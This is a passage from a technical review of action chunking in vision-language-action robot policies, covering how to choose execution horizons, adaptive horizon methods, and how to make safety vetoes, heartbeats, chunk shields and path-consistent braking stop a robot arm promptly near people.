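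Their own method, bidirectional decoding, replans at every action, but each time it samples many chunks and picks one that is close to the previous plan, close to the other samples from the trained policy, and far from the samples of a poorly trained version. This increased the computing time in the block-pushing task from 13 to 26 ms. In a test with 20 attempts per method, a UR5 arm grasped a cup that someone was pulling along on a string about twice as often with bidirectional decoding as with the alternatives. Like the soft mask, however, the method favours the old plan, which is a drawback after a veto.

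Li and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied the choice of H and s for π0.5 with moving objects. They used two simulators and a Franka arm that picked cubes from a conveyor belt, put a cylinder into a moving cup and grasped a rolling can. They trained a separate policy for each value of H. In both simulators, the best H was one second of motion, which was 25 actions in one and 30 in the other. They explain that with longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan for an object that had since moved. This problem comes from executing too much of the chunk, so a long H with a short s should avoid most of it.

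On the conveyor belt, the policy did best at s = 5 after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but at s = 15 after 5,000 steps. The longer-trained policy barely moved the robot during the first few actions of each chunk, so replanning every five actions kept repeating the slow start. With this policy, successful attempts took an average of 15.1 seconds at s = 5, compared with 8.6 seconds at s = 15.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, observed the same stalling with π0.5 on another Franka arm. The robot scored zero at s = 5 and 82% at s = 10 on putting a cube on a plate. A short horizon can therefore make a robot fail its task, even though the formulas predict faster reactions.

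Short horizons also need asynchronous execution. At s = 10, Li and colleagues' synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of attempts on the conveyor belt, while the asynchronous methods succeeded in 60 to 75%. With synchronous execution, shorter chunks mean more pauses, and the cubes keep moving during each one.

The team also concluded that smooth joins between chunks matter more than low latency alone. The best method on the belt was ABPolicy, which represents motion as smooth curves and fits the start of each new curve to the actions just executed. Real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, although in a separate test with stationary objects its first action took about 0.33 seconds to arrive and FASTER's took 0.1. This comparison doesn't fully separate smoothness from latency, because the team's version of FASTER also used a frozen prefix to smooth the joins. The belt was also slow enough that,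 even at its top speed of 5 cm per second, a cube would move only about 1.2 cm during the 0.23-second difference in latency. Table tennis leaves much less time to react, which may be why low latency seemed to help more there.

Running the same chunks at 30 actions per second instead of 20 raised ABPolicy's successes on the fast belt from 2 to 14 out of 15 attempts, and FASTER's from 0 to 5. The higher rate shortens Δt, and therefore the reaction time, but the arm also moves 1.5 times as fast, which makes its minimum braking distance 2.25 times as long.

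These results come from small samples. Most of the real-robot comparisons used 15 to 20 attempts per setting, and the researchers moved the cup and the can by hand, so no two attempts were identical. The two policy versions' best results, 71% and 67%, are 32 and 30 successes in 45 attempts. The effects of stalling and synchronous pauses are large enough to trust, but the samples are too small to reliably rank methods with similar scores. The experiments measured whether the robot caught an object, not whether it avoided a person.

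### Changing the horizon from chunk to chunk

Since the best s depends on the situation, several teams let software choose it for every chunk. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the policy's uncertainty. Their method samples 20 chunks from the same observation and measures how much they disagree about each action, expressed as entropy. It then averages the entropy over the first s actions, written Ē, and cuts the chunk where this average rises most sharply:

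$$s^{*} = \max\!\left(\arg\max_{s}\,(\bar{E}_{s+1} - \bar{E}_{s}),\; \xi\right)$$

The lower limit ξ makes sure the robot moves at least a little before it replans. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the method set long horizons while the gripper approached or carried the object and short ones around the grasp.

In simulation, the adaptive method did only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed horizon. On 24 kitchen tasks, the policy GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59.7% of attempts at its default horizon of 16 actions, 61.2% at a fixed horizon of eight, and 62.0% with the adaptive method. On a real arm, the adaptive method raised success from 67% to 82%, but the team compared it only with the ordinary policy, not with other fixed horizons.

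Li and colleagues tried adaptive action chunking on their conveyor belt, where it never beat the best fixed horizon and failed on the stationary and fast belts. They argue that entropy triggers replanning at the wrong moments. Entropy is high when the scene is unfamiliar or several actions are equally good, but a new image doesn't change the decision in either case. When the policy is confident, entropy is low, so the robot executes much of the chunk before replanning, even when the object will soon have moved. Sampling 20 chunks also doubled the time to first action, from about 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. Liang and colleagues measured an increase of only 23 ms, from 83 to 106 ms, on a data-centre graphics card, so the added delay depends heavily on the setup.

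The same problem with confidence arises when a hand appears after the policy's last observation. If that observation showed an empty table, the policy has high confidence in a motion across it and commits the robot to a long chunk. A hand that wasn't yet in the image can't make the sampled actions differ.

AutoHorizon, the method in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, needs only one chunk. It uses the policy's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the policy draws on each part of the input and on the other actions when it calculates each action. Wang and colleagues found that all the actions in a chunk draw on the same parts of the image, so the later ones rely on increasingly outdated information. They also found that the actions draw strongly on the first and last actions of the chunk, and this influence drops off sharply after a short distance. AutoHorizon estimates where the drop occurs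 and ends execution there. The estimate adds almost no computing time.

With π0.5 and H = 50, AutoHorizon beat the best fixed horizon on LIBERO by about half a percentage point or less. Finding the best fixed horizon took a search over all possible values, so AutoHorizon's main advantage is avoiding this search. A poor choice of fixed horizon can greatly reduce success, which on one group of tasks fell from 95% at s = 10 to 72% at s = 50. With H = 10, running the whole chunk was usually best. On the real arm, AutoHorizon scored 92% at putting the cube on the plate, against 82% for the best fixed horizon, but each setting had only ten attempts and scores varied widely.

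Other methods use different signals. *PACE* (2026) applies a fixed rule to the predicted motion to distinguish smooth transit from contact. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) trains a small additional module to choose s from the observation and the chunk. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) predicts the consequences of several candidate chunks and ends execution where they diverge.

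Some researchers adapt the horizon to replan less often. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, generate several chunks, discard those that change most when the starting noise changes slightly, and run the one that stays stable longest. This cut policy calls by 25 to 60%. Fewer calls save computing time on a small onboard computer, but the robot also uses fewer observations.

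Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, make longer chunks more accurate so that the robot can execute each one in full. They found that errors within a chunk peak where the robot changes from one part of a task to another, such as from approaching to grasping, and that these peaks grow with chunk length. Their method, reliable action-chunk extension (RACE), runs one extra denoising step to predict when these changes will occur, then uses that timing as an input when generating the chunk. On a real pick-and-place task with 50 attempts per setting, fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 36% at s = 5 and 48% at s = 20, while RACE reached 66% at s = 20. At s = 5, the robot also stood idle for about two seconds per attempt because it ran out of actions before the next chunk arrived.

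The same team ran AutoHorizon and PACE on VLABench, another simulated benchmark. Both raised the success rate of π0.5 from 24.6% to about 25%, averaging roughly nine actions per chunk. Further fine-tuning with a fixed horizon of ten raised it to 32%, and RACE reached 34% with the same horizon. The extra training, which may account for much of the difference, helped far more than adapting the horizon.

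RACE has a safety drawback because going from 5 to 20 actions adds 15 control periods to the longest reaction time, or 300 ms at 50 actions per second. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and write that using such policies near people requires additional safeguards.

All these methods choose s when the chunk is ready, using an image taken before execution starts. An event during execution can't shorten the chunk unless a separate monitor interrupts it, so the longest reaction time depends on the largest s the method may choose. AutoHorizon and adaptive action chunking choose their longest horizons during free movement between objects, when the arm is often moving fastest.

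### A procedure for choosing H and s

The evidence supports the following order of work. The example again uses δ = 120 ms and Δt = 20 ms.

1. Measure δ on the finished robot, including the network and with all the software running. Use a value that slow replies rarely exceed, because the average hides the cases that matter. The smallest usable s is δ/Δt rounded up, which is 6 here.
2. Decide how long the robot may take to react to changes that the policy itself has to handle, such as an object that slips or rolls. Call this limit T. In asynchronous execution, s can be at most (T − δ)/Δt. For T = 400 ms, that is 14 actions. If T is below about 2δ, no value of s is short enough, and the robot needs a faster policy or a judge.
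3. Choose an H of about one second, and check that it is at least s + d. A longer H is acceptable if the policy already has one, provided that s stays within the limit from step 2.
4. Test several values of s in that range on the real robot, with asynchronous execution and the method that will join the chunks in use. Include moving objects, and watch for stalling at the short end. Ten attempts per value will reveal a robot that stalls, but they won't separate 70% from 80%.
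5. If several values succeed about equally often, take the smallest. If the robot stalls at 6 and 8 but works equally well at 10, 12 and 14, then s = 10 gives a longest reaction time of 320 ms.
6. Repeat the test after every round of training, since the best s can change even when the task and the robot stay the same.

An adaptive method needs a fixed upper limit on s, which replaces s in the formula. δ should include the method's extra computing time, and the method should beat the best fixed horizon from step 4 rather than the policy's default.

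People's safety should not depend on the limit T in step 2, because no horizon guarantees that the new chunk will avoid a hand.

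## Making a veto take effect inside a running chunk

A judge can stop an arm sooner than the policy can replan, but only if some program checks for a veto while the chunk is still running. An engineer can put that check in the policy server, the client that holds the action queue, the trajectory controller or the motor drives. The choice determines how long the arm keeps following the chunk after the veto.

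### Where to attach the veto

The table uses the earlier values (H = 50, s = 25, d = 6, Δt = 20 ms) and an arm moving at half a metre per second. The distances don't include braking.

| Where a program reads the veto | Longest wait | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy server, which then stops replying | 880 ms | 44 cm |
| Policy server, which sends a stop as its next reply | 500 ms | 25 cm |
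| Client, each time it switches to a new chunk | 500 ms | 25 cm |
| Client, before every action | 20 ms | 1 cm |
| Trajectory controller, every cycle | 0.5–2 ms | up to 1 mm |
| Motor drive | none from the software above it | none |

The policy server is the worst place to enforce a veto because it can't control actions it has already sent. If it responds to a veto by sending no more chunks, but has just delivered one, the client still has 44 actions to run. A client that checks for a veto only when it switches chunks can respond up to sΔt, or 500 ms, late. If it checks before every action, the delay is at most Δt. This change may only require moving one line of code from the outer loop to the inner one.

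The code that checks for a veto must run in a separate thread from the policy call. According to Hugging Face, the main loop in the default mode of LeRobot's deployment tool blocks until the policy has computed an action, so a check in that loop has to wait for the policy. The judge should also send its veto straight to the client. Sending it through a remote policy server adds network time, which Black and colleagues put at 10 to 20 ms on a local network, and the veto is lost if the server crashes.

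A trajectory controller is a program that interpolates between the policy's targets and commands the motors 500 to 2,000 times a second. If it already holds part of the chunk, as in MoveIt Pro, the veto has to reach the controller too.

A stop at the drive works even if every program above it has crashed, but it doesn't empty the queue of targets. The client may keep sending targets to an arm that can't follow them, and when someone re-enables the drives, the latest target may be far from the arm's current position. A veto therefore has to reach the lowest program that can stop the arm in a controlled way, and it also has to clear the queue so that the remaining targets don't set the arm moving again.

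### The chunk that arrives after the veto

When a judge issues a veto, the policy may already be computing the chunk that will refill the flushed queue. The loop that Black and colleagues published for real-time chunking keeps the current chunk in an array and counts the actions taken from it. Flushing therefore means overwriting the array with a stop command, but a chunk already being computed would then replace that command.

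| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The loop copies the latest camera image, which shows no hand, and starts inference. |
| 40 ms | A judge detects the hand and vetoes the motion. The client flushes the queue and the arm begins to stop. |
| 120 ms | The new chunk arrives. The loop installs it at once, and the arm starts moving towards the hand again. |

The loop contains no step that checks whether the new chunk is still wanted.

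The restart can be rougher than the original motion. If the controller has kept requesting an action every 20 ms, the loop continues at action 6 of the new chunk, whose target is where the arm would have been after 120 ms of uninterrupted movement. But the arm began to stop at 40 ms, so at half a metre per second it is 4 cm behind that target, less the distance it covered while braking. Position control then commands the arm to close that gap in a single control period.

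If the controller instead stops asking for actions during the veto, the loop starts no new inference, because it waits until the robot has taken 25 actions. The inference already in progress still finishes, and its chunk stays in the array. The first request after the pause gets an action from that chunk, however old the image used to compute it.

Hugging Face's sample code for real-time chunking has the same gap, so a developer who adds a flush to it also has to add a check before the new chunk enters the queue.

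The remedy is to number the requests. Each request for a chunk carries the current version number, every veto increases that number, and the client discards any chunk that comes back with an old one:

```
version = 0
stopped = False

def veto():                          # called by any judge
    with lock:
        version += 1
        stopped = True
        queue.clear()
        controller.stop()

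def request_chunk():                 # background thread
    with lock:
        if stopped: return
        v = version
        obs = latest_observation()
        left_over = queue.left_over()
    chunk = policy(obs, left_over)   # about 120 ms, lock released
    with lock:
        if v == version and not stopped:
            queue.merge(chunk)       # otherwise discard it

def send_next_action():              # every control period
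    with lock:
        if not stopped:
            controller.send(queue.get())
```

If the request at 0 ms carried number 7, the veto at 40 ms raises the number to 8. The chunk that arrives at 120 ms still carries 7, so the client drops it.

The code needs both the number and the flag. Without the flag, the background thread would find the queue empty after the veto, request a chunk under number 8 and restart the arm with it. The number is needed too, because if someone lifted the veto at 100 ms, the flag would no longer block the old chunk at 120 ms.

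Without the lock, the background thread could find the version numbers equal and then merge the chunk just after a veto had emptied the queue. The client also holds the lock while sending each action. Otherwise it could take an action from the queue just before the veto and deliver it just after the controller had received the stop. If the client and the controller run on separate computers, messages can still arrive out of order, so each command should also carry the version number and the controller should check it.

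### Revocable permission in NavGPT-3

*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes numbered commands in a complete design for robots that follow route instructions through buildings. A large language model called the Planner chooses what to do next, taking 3 to 19 seconds per decision. A VLA policy drives the robot. Once or twice a second it predicts eight waypoints, and the robot follows only the first before the next prediction. Other programs check for obstacles or review the route while the robot moves.

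Above these programs sits a runtime, which resembles an operating system and decides which of them may move the robot. It grants this permission, called motion authority, to one operation at a time. Every permission has a version number, and every command carries the number under which a program issued it. A filter on the robot considers a command eligible if its operation holds the permission, its number is current and its preconditions still hold. The filter then outputs

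$$u_{\text{robot}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{stop}} & \text{if } p_{\text{stop}} = 1 \text{ or no command is eligible} \\ \text{Protect}(O, u_{\text{task}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, u_task is the eligible command and Protect is a fast check of that command against fresh sensor data O. The flag p_stop stays set until something explicitly clears it. The filter sends a stop whenever no command is eligible, so revoking the permission halts the robot without needing a response from the Planner or the policy.

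The runtime has to deal with several events at once, and it ranks them in this order:

1. protective stops and timeouts of the control loop
2. limits on the length of an episode
3. messages that an operation has finished
4. requests to review the route

Events of equal rank take effect in the order they arrive. Each event carries a version number, timestamp and sequence number, so the runtime can discard a message about an operation that a stop has already ended. For example, if an obstacle detection arrives at the same time as the policy's message that it has finished, the runtime stops the robot first, then discards the message because it refers to a permission that no longer exists.

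A protective stop revokes the permission immediately and raises the version number. A routine change of control, such as a route correction, waits until the current motion step ends, which may take most of a second at one or two steps a second. A veto sent through the ordinary handover mechanism would be delayed in the same way. The Planner may keep reasoning during a protective stop, but its late replies can't move the robot. Motion resumes only with fresh observations and a new permission.

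Zhou and colleagues tested this on a Go2, a four-legged robot. In one scenario they triggered a hazard, delayed a model's reply, and sent an outdated command to the filter again. The robot accepted a command issued under a revoked permission in 11 of 30 trials when the Planner used its tools without the runtime. With a runtime that handled detections only at the next regular control step, it did so in 6 or 8 of 30, depending on whether the Planner and the policy ran at the same time or took turns. With immediate revocation, it did so in 1 or 3 of 30. Immediate revocation also stopped the robot several times sooner.

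The drop from 11 to 1 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 1 and 3 may well be. The count should be zero under the rule as written, so the one remaining case suggests a gap in the implementation, such as a moment when the filter still held the old number. Teams building such a filter should therefore test it with delayed and repeated messages, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### Expiry times and heartbeats

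Version numbers work only if a veto arrives. Two other safeguards cover the cases in which a message is late or never comes.

An expiry time is the latest moment at which the client may send an action to the controller. It mainly limits how long the robot runs on one old image when the policy server stops replying. In the example, the robot normally uses a chunk up to action 30, which starts 600 ms after the observation. If the next chunk doesn't arrive, the client keeps sending the 19 remaining actions for another 380 ms. An expiry time just above 600 ms would prevent this, but it would also interrupt the motion whenever a reply was slightly late. A practical value is between 600 ms and one second.

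Expiry times can't replace version numbers. When the unwanted chunk arrives at 120 ms, its seventh action is due at that moment, so a check on timing alone wouldn't reject it. The two safeguards need different information in each request, and some software already includes both. In a ROS-based inference service documented by openEuler, an open-source operating system project, every request contains the observation time and an inference identifier. The client should set and compare the times on its own clock, since the server's clock may differ.

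A heartbeat is a message that a judge sends at regular intervals to confirm that it is working and has found no reason to stop. If none arrives within a set timeout, the client acts as if the judge had issued a veto. Without heartbeats, the client can't distinguish a crashed judge from one that has detected no danger, so the robot carries on unprotected and nobody nearby is warned.

Suppose a judge checks the scene ten times a second and the timeout is 250 ms, which tolerates one lost message. If the judge fails just after sending a message, the arm moves unguarded for nearly 250 ms, or about 12.5 cm at half a metre per second. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more false stops. If one message in 10,000 gets lost, a robot that stops at every loss will stop 3.6 times an hour. A robot that stops only after two losses in a row will stop about once in 2,800 hours if the losses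 are independent. Network faults tend to come in bursts, so it will stop more often than that.

The judge should send a heartbeat at the end of each check and include the timestamp of the image it used. A separate thread that sends heartbeats on a timer would keep sending them after the camera had frozen.

Stopping is the right response to silence if people's safety depends on the judge and the robot is safe at rest, as an arm at a table usually is. Continuing can be reasonable if the judge only tracks whether the task is going well, because its silence doesn't make the motion more dangerous, and stopping while pouring a drink may spill it. A large model that takes several seconds per decision can't provide a useful heartbeat for a moving arm, but it can still issue vetoes while a faster judge, such as a distance sensor, provides the heartbeat.

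NavGPT-3 stops the robot when its control loop times out. The timeout has the same priority as an obstacle and sets the same flag. A missing heartbeat from a judge could also set that flag without any change to the filter.

### What LeRobot and ROS 2 do when a motion is cancelled

Widely used robot software can already replace or cancel a motion, but these features are designed mainly for smooth operation, and some have surprising effects during a veto.

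LeRobot's asynchronous client sends a new observation whenever its queue drops below a set fraction of a full chunk. Hugging Face recommends starting with half. Flushing the queue triggers a request that will refill it. One thread receives chunks and merges whatever arrives, while another runs them. The published description of the client includes no command to cancel an inference. The server also finishes one observation before it accepts another, so a request sent after the veto at 40 ms would wait until the unwanted inference ended at about 120 ms. The new chunk would arrive at about 240 ms.

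A stop has to bypass the queue. The client can be set to blend overlapping actions, and it would then average any stop commands in the queue with the motion in the next chunk.

To save computing time, the server skips observations that resemble the last one it used, but it compares only the robot's joint positions. If a hand appears in front of a stationary arm, the server may therefore skip the image that shows the hand. Hugging Face acknowledges that the filter doesn't respond to changes in the surroundings. The client can mark an observation as one the server must process, and it should do so for the first observation after a veto.

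Ending an episode in LeRobot's deployment tool doesn't always stop the robot. Hugging Face notes that in continuous recording mode, the queue carries over from one episode to the next, and the robot doesn't reset in between.

ROS 2 is the current version of the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software. Its joint trajectory controller moves the joints through a series of timed positions. ROS's *joint_trajectory_controller* describes two ways to send a trajectory. The sender can submit it as a goal, which the controller monitors and the sender can cancel, or publish it as a message on a topic, a one-way channel with no reply. The controller's new support for action chunks, which turns bare positions into a smooth curve, works only on the topic. A developer who uses it therefore has no monitoring and no goal to cancel.

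According to ROS's *Decelerate on cancel*, when a sender cancels a goal, the controller by default holds the current position immediately, but an optional setting makes it slow down gradually. A sender using the topic stops the robot by sending another trajectory that ends at rest. ROS's *Trajectory Representation* describes how the controller combines this trajectory with the running one, and three details of that process can keep the stop from working.

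The first is the timestamp. The controller discards any points whose time has passed. If every point in the trajectory has passed, it rejects the message and continues the old motion. A stop that arrives late, or comes from a computer whose clock is behind, could be rejected this way. A stop should therefore carry a timestamp of zero, which means "start now".

The second detail is the new trajectory's start time. If that time is in the future, the controller follows the old trajectory until then, which smooths the handover between chunks but keeps the arm on the vetoed path.

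The third is the list of joints. If the controller accepts messages that name only some of the joints, the others keep following their original motion to its end. ROS's *GSoC 2026*, which describes the project that added this behaviour, presents it as an improvement because the unnamed joints used to freeze. Freezing would have been better for a veto, so a stop message has to name every joint.

Timestamps could also make points expire, since the controller drops any whose time has passed. However, the smoothing for chunks continues an ongoing motion only if the message has a timestamp of zero. With any other timestamp, the controller plans the chunk as if the arm were starting from rest. To keep the motion continuous, the client has to check expiry times itself before it sends a chunk.

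The controller does respond safely if the policy stops sending actions. Every smoothed chunk ends at rest, so the robot finishes the last chunk and stands still. Finishing a full chunk of 50 actions can take a second, which is a reason to send the controller a few actions at a time. The project's demonstrations ran on simulated hardware, and ROS lists tests on real arms as the next step.

### Checking a chunk before releasing it

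A judge can also examine a chunk before a motion begins and release only the part it approves. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places such a check, called a shield, between a VLA policy and the controller.

The shield first builds a three-dimensional picture of the obstacles from a colour and depth camera. A vision-language model works out from the instruction which object the robot should grasp and where it should put it, and the shield removes these from the obstacles, since the robot has to touch them. It then predicts how the gripper will respond to the chunk. The arm doesn't jump to each target but approaches it with some lag, which the shield models as

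$$\ddot{p} = \omega^2\,(p^{\text{goal}} - p) - 2\omega\,\dot{p}$$

where p is the gripper's position, p^goal is the target and ω sets how quickly the arm responds. From the predicted positions, the shield calculates the distance d between each moving body a (the gripper and any object it carries) and the nearest obstacle at every step k. It releases the first g actions, where

$$g = \min\left(\left\{k : \min_a\,(d_{a,k} - \delta_a) \le 0\right\} \cup \{H\}\right)$$

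The shield cuts the chunk just before the first action that would bring a body within its safety distance δ. If no action would do so, g equals H and the whole chunk passes. If the first action would already do so, the shield withholds the chunk, moves the arm a short way up and back, and checks again with a new image.

A robot running π0.5 touched something it should have avoided in 52.6% of 900 simulated episodes, even after the policy was trained on almost 20,000 safe demonstrations. With the shield, this fell to 6.1%. The robot finished its task without a violation about as often as before, in 25.3% of episodes without the shield and 25.6% with it. In roughly two thirds of the shielded episodes, it neither violated a constraint nor completed the task. The shield mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks, which is worthwhile for safety but doesn't make the policy more capable.

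The result also depends on which policy the shield is applied to. With three policies that had no such safety training, the shield reduced violations from 61–71% to 17–26%. Wang and colleagues also tested a real arm, placing an obstacle in its way when its policy had never seen one. The arm completed the task without contact in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none of 20 without it.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) instead checks whether a chunk resembles what worked before, using stored images and actions from successful runs. Five times a second, the system computes two scores. One measures how closely the current camera images match stored ones, and the other measures how far the first 40 actions of the policy's latest 100-action chunk are from the actions that followed in the stored runs. The system rejects a chunk if either score is worse than about 95% of the scores from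 a separate set of successful demonstrations. After two rejections in a row, it hands control to an operator, who steers the robot with a second pair of arms. These arms follow the robot's movements while the policy is in control, so the robot doesn't jump when the operator takes over.

Tang and Zhi tested the handover by moving a box 5 cm while the robot was about to open its lid. The system called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of ten undisturbed ones. Two older methods missed 20 to 60% of the disturbances and raised false alarms in 80 to 90% of undisturbed runs.

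This perfect score is weak evidence of speed, because Tang and Zhi counted a handover as correct if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp. The system evaluates every 200 ms and needs two rejections, so a disturbance just after an evaluation leads to a handover 400 ms later at the earliest, and the robot executes 12 actions in that time. That is soon enough to save a failing task but too late to protect a hand. The handover also works only if an operator is ready at the controls.

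In another test, the researchers removed the image score so that the system checked only the actions, and it detected none of the ten moved boxes. The policy was still proposing motions like those that had worked before, so the actions looked normal, and only the images showed that the box had moved.

The same thing happens to any approved chunk when the scene changes after the check. The shield compares the arm's predicted path with obstacle positions from the latest camera image, and the chunk stays approved even if a hand then enters the path. On average, CarryOn takes 171 ms to process the camera images and 21 ms to check the actions. If it released 25 actions of 20 ms each, the last one would end almost 0.7 seconds after the image used to check it. A hand that was already visible but moving would cause the same problem, because the shield predicts only the robot's motion.

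Releasing fewer actions at a time narrows this gap. Rechecking the remaining actions with every new image and withdrawing those that fail also narrows it, because the shield can then veto a chunk that is already running. With CarryOn's timings, a hand that appeared just after one image would go unseen for up to 192 ms until the next, and the result would take another 192 ms. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 19 cm in those 384 ms. A robot that works near people therefore still needs a faster sensor that sends its veto directly to the controller.

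## Bringing the robot to rest along the chunk's path

A flush empties the queue, but the arm is still moving and its controller still has the last command it received. What the robot does next depends on what the policy's actions represent.

| Each action is | If no more actions arrive | What a stop has to send |
|---|---|---|
| a position | the robot goes to the last target and holds it | targets that slow down along the path |
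| a position increment | the same, if the controller adds each increment to the previous target | increments that shrink to zero |
| a velocity | the robot keeps moving until a timeout | velocities that fall to zero |
| a force or torque | the robot keeps pushing | commands from a separate controller that brakes, then holds |

An arm under position control comes closest to stopping by itself. But at half a metre per second, the last target may be only about a centimetre ahead, so the controller brakes as hard as it can and the arm may overshoot.

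Some controllers add each increment to the measured position instead of the previous target. If the arm sags slightly under a load, each zero increment resets the target to the lower position, and the arm creeps downwards.

Force control has no command that means "stay here". Commanding zero torque lets the arm fall or, if the controller compensates for gravity, coast until friction or an obstacle stops it.

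Flushing the action queue can make it harder to stop well, because path-consistent braking slows the arm along the chunk's path and the flush deletes that path. An arm moving at half a metre per second that takes 3 cm to stop needs the next three or four actions to brake this way. The client should copy those actions before it clears the queue, unless the controller already has a stop prepared.

### How hard an arm can brake

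Two limits determine how quickly an arm can stop. One is on acceleration, which here means how fast the arm loses speed. The other is on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk shakes the arm and whatever it carries. For a joint turning steadily at speed v, with acceleration limit a and jerk limit j, the shortest stop takes

$$T = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{a}{j}, \qquad \text{and the joint turns a further } \frac{vT}{2},$$

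provided that v is at least a²/j. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, planned the motions of a Franka arm with a = 10 rad/s² and j = 400 rad/s³. With those limits, a joint turning at 1 rad/s needs 125 ms and 0.06 rad to stop. A gripper half a metre from that joint moves at 0.5 m/s and travels another 3 cm.

A robot can use higher limits for stopping than for normal motion. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses limits that are gentle on the joints for normal motion and raises them to the manufacturer's physical limits for braking.

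To stay on the path, all the joints have to slow down together. The controller can do this by running the planned motion q_I on a clock s that slows to a halt:

$$q(t) = q_I(s(t)), \qquad \ddot q = q_I'\,\ddot s + q_I''\,\dot s^2$$

The clock's rate ṡ falls from 1 to 0. In the second formula, the first term comes from the change in the clock's rate, and the second is the acceleration that the planned motion already requires, for example to follow a bend. In a sharp bend, the second term can use up much of the limit, so the arm takes longer to stop.

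### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column of the table follows Universal Robots' *Glossary* and *Stop Categories*, which describe the company's own arms.

| Category | Power while stopping | Power at standstill | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off immediately | off | the arm can leave it |
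| 1 | on | off | the arm follows it |
| 2 | on | on | the arm follows it |

According to Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial equipment, a risk assessment determines which of these a machine must provide. A Category 0 stop works even if the motion software has failed. Universal Robots uses it when an arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related controls have a fault. Each joint then brakes independently as fast as it can, so the gripper can swing off the path. Other machines may coast, and in *Definitions*, Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area until the machines have stopped.

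For an ordinary veto, a Category 2 stop usually fits best because the arm stays on its path, keeps hold of its load and can continue later. But this stop depends on working software, so a separate monitor should trigger a Category 0 or 1 stop if the arm doesn't slow down as planned.

Engineers also need to check which path the arm would follow as it stops. The manufacturer's descriptions are written for a controller that holds a programmed path. If a VLA client sends one target at a time, the controller may have only the next centimetre of the chunk. Pressing the robot's stop button may then produce a different motion from a stop the client planned.

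### How PACS keeps a stop ready

Römer and colleagues call their method path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. It plans a stop before the arm needs one, and repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy generates a chunk of joint-position increments. PACS adds them up from the arm's current position to obtain a series of waypoints.
2. PACS computes the fastest trajectory through the waypoints that respects every joint's limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 ms.
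3. Up to a thousand times a second, PACS takes the next short stretch of this trajectory and appends a stop along the same path. The appended stop is called a failsafe trajectory.
4. PACS calculates the space the robot could occupy during this combined motion and the space a person could reach in the same time, then checks whether contact is possible.
5. If the motion passes, the arm executes the next stretch. If it fails, the arm executes the last stop that passed.
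6. Once a later check passes, the arm speeds up again along the path. When the next chunk is due, the cycle restarts.

The check in step 4 requires that, at every time t until the arm is at rest,

$$C_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap C_{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad E_{\text{robot}}(t) \le E_{\text{safe}}$$

Each C is a region of space and E is kinetic energy. If the task allows no contact, E_safe is zero, so the robot must be stationary before anyone could touch it. If the task involves contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, E_safe is a small energy below the thresholds for pain and injury. One check takes 0.2 ms on average.

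The safety argument works by induction. Suppose the arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. PACS checks a plan to move for 1 ms and then brake. The plan passes, so the arm moves for 1 ms. PACS then checks a plan to move for another millisecond and brake, but a hand has come closer and this plan fails. The arm now executes the stop from the first plan, which has already passed the check and starts from the arm's current position. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the robot never has to find a new stop in an emergency. Each check must finish before the arm has to act on it, so Thumm and Althoff's earlier version works one step ahead.

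### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only under several assumptions. The first is that sensors measure the position of everyone nearby, with a known maximum error and delay. If a shelf hides someone's arm from every sensor, the check can't account for it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe the safety layer beneath PACS in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. They used a motion-tracking system, but they write that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work.

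People must also stay within assumed limits on speed and, in PACS, acceleration. Thumm and colleagues cite ISO 13855 in assuming that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. Thumm and Althoff cite the same standard for a limit of 2 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. A filter that protects hands should therefore use at least 2 m/s.

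The proof assumes that the arm follows its planned trajectory within a known error. A heavier load than expected could cause a larger error. Where contact is allowed, Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful collision. The proof treats a stationary robot as safe, even though a person can still walk into it.

PACS also requires a client that uses real-time chunking to track progress along the path instead of elapsed time. When the arm slows down, it no longer reaches action 20 after 20 control periods, so a client that counts elapsed time would skip actions that the arm has not yet reached.

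### What braking costs the task

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark while a sphere moved across the table as an obstacle. They used a diffusion policy rather than a VLA. The results table gives the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. PACS and its single-action version each have two scores, the first for the mode that forbids contact and the second for the mode that limits the energy of contact.

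| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with braking off ("OFF") | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| PACS, one action at a time | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

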